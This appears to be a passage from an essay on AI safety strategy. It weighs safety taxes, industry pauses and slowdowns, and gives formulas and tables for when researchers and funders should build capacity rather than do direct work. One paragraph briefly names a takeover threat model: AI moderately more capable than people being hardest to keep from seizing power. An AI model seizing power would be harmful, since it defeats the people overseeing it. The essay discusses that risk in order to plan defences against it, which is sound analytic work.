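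The US government has not required anybody to slow down. In August, the White House planned to vet leading models before their general release. But President Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and the White House accord is voluntary. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger everyone. By late November, some senators were calling for action, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, but the limits Amodei wants were still proposals.

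### When extra time is most useful

A safety tax is the share of resources that developers must spend to keep a technology safe. In *safety tax functions* (2024), Cotton-Barratt lets this share change as the technology becomes more capable. The tax might fall to zero once somebody solves the problem, stay constant, or rise and then fall.

For AI, he expects it to rise and then fall. He thinks systems about as capable as people would find it hard to seize power, because AI companies have far more resources and would be watching for trouble. Mature superintelligence may also take fairly little effort to make safe, since researchers will have found designs that need little supervision. The most dangerous period is probably in between, when AI is mildly to moderately more capable than people. By then AI may have automated capabilities research much faster than safety research, partly because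 gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety.

This gives people who want to delay AI a reason to care about when a pause happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can fall at most two months behind its rivals, and that making the next generation safe takes one month today and six months at the peak. The company could do the work today without a pause, but at the peak it would need an industry-wide pause of four months. Cotton-Barratt therefore wants more political work now, to prepare governments and companies to accept a high safety tax later. He also wants safety work on early systems to continue, because nobody can do it afterwards, and support for uses of AI that improve safety research and cooperation. He is not very confident about where the peak lies.

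Competition makes it harder for developers to spend on safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model in which rival developers divide their spending between safety and performance, so whatever a developer spends on safety makes it less competitive. A rule that binds every developer removes much of that disadvantage.

### Delay as direct work

Campaigning for a delay is direct work that can be compared with research. There were about 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, so a one-year delay would give them about 600 more researcher-years. If those years are as useful as any others, a year of campaigning is worth as much as a year of research when it raises the chance of a one-year delay by 1 in 600. This threshold falls as the field grows.

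Delay also has downsides. With Cook and Corlouer's standard inputs, including their 2% discount for other catastrophes, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 0.6 percentage points. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, if the difficulty of making AI safe spans four orders of magnitude and the total work done grows by 26% a year, an extra year raises that chance by about 2.5 points. This comparison omits the people AI might have cured during that year and the chance that an authoritarian government catches up.

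Cook and Corlouer thought that if spending could change AI's arrival date in their model, the best plan would shift from research towards influence. But they expected funders to have so little power to delay AI, especially if it was coming soon, that the results would hardly change. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence against that expectation, since the companies chose to pause and did so only for weeks. Still, influence may be easier to use now that the heads of two leading companies are asking for common rules, and it fades quickly in Cook and Corlouer's model. Anybody who has influence over AI policy therefore has a good reason to use it soon.

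### How a delay changes the small model

Suppose everyone knows that AI will not arrive for the next D years, and that the hazard rate then returns to h. Somebody who waits T years, where T is at least D, runs no risk of being too late during the first D years. Work done today also has D more years to go out of date before it can matter. The small model's formula becomes:

multiplier from waiting = e^((g−h)T) × e^((h+d)D)

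The table shows the value of waiting three years, relative to working today, if direct work loses 3% of its value each year. The medians are the ones people held before they learned of the delay.

| Median arrival before the delay | Growth rate g | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years off | 20% | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.68 |
| 5 years off | 5% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
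| 2 years off | 20% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| 2 years off | 5% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

A two-year delay reverses the advice in the second and third rows. The delay makes much less difference if AI is 25 years away, because the risk of missing the deadline was already small.

The best time to wait can differ from three years. The known-date formula, e^((g+d)T), applies during the delay, and the constant-hazard formula applies after it. Someone with a two-year median and 20% growth should therefore build until the delay ends, then switch immediately to direct work. That is worth 1.26 times as much as working today if the delay lasts one year, and 1.58 times if it lasts two. The funder whose money grows by 5% gains 8% from a one-year delay and 17% from a two-year delay by doing the same. Diminishing returns and serial depth are still reasons to do some direct work throughout.

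A general slowdown has a different effect from a fixed pause. If AI progress runs at half speed indefinitely, a two-year median becomes a four-year median and the hazard rate falls from 34.7% to 17.3%. That is below 20%, so the researcher should switch from direct work to building capacity, and the advice stays the same for as long as the slowdown lasts. The funder should keep his money invested only if his median was more than about seven years before the slowdown.

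Neither calculation fits a pause by one company, because its rivals may still build transformative AI in the meantime. The hazard may also be higher after a pause than before it if companies have saved up improvements from smaller experiments. People who expect that should finish building capacity before the pause ends.

The spending models give a similar but weaker result. In Cook and Corlouer's table, moving the median from 2030 to 2040 lowers the best spending rate by 7 to 29 percentage points, depending on how hard safety is. If that drop is spread evenly over the decade, a two-year delay would lower the rate by about 1 to 6 points. With medium difficulty and a 2030 median, funders would still spend about 26% of their capital a year.
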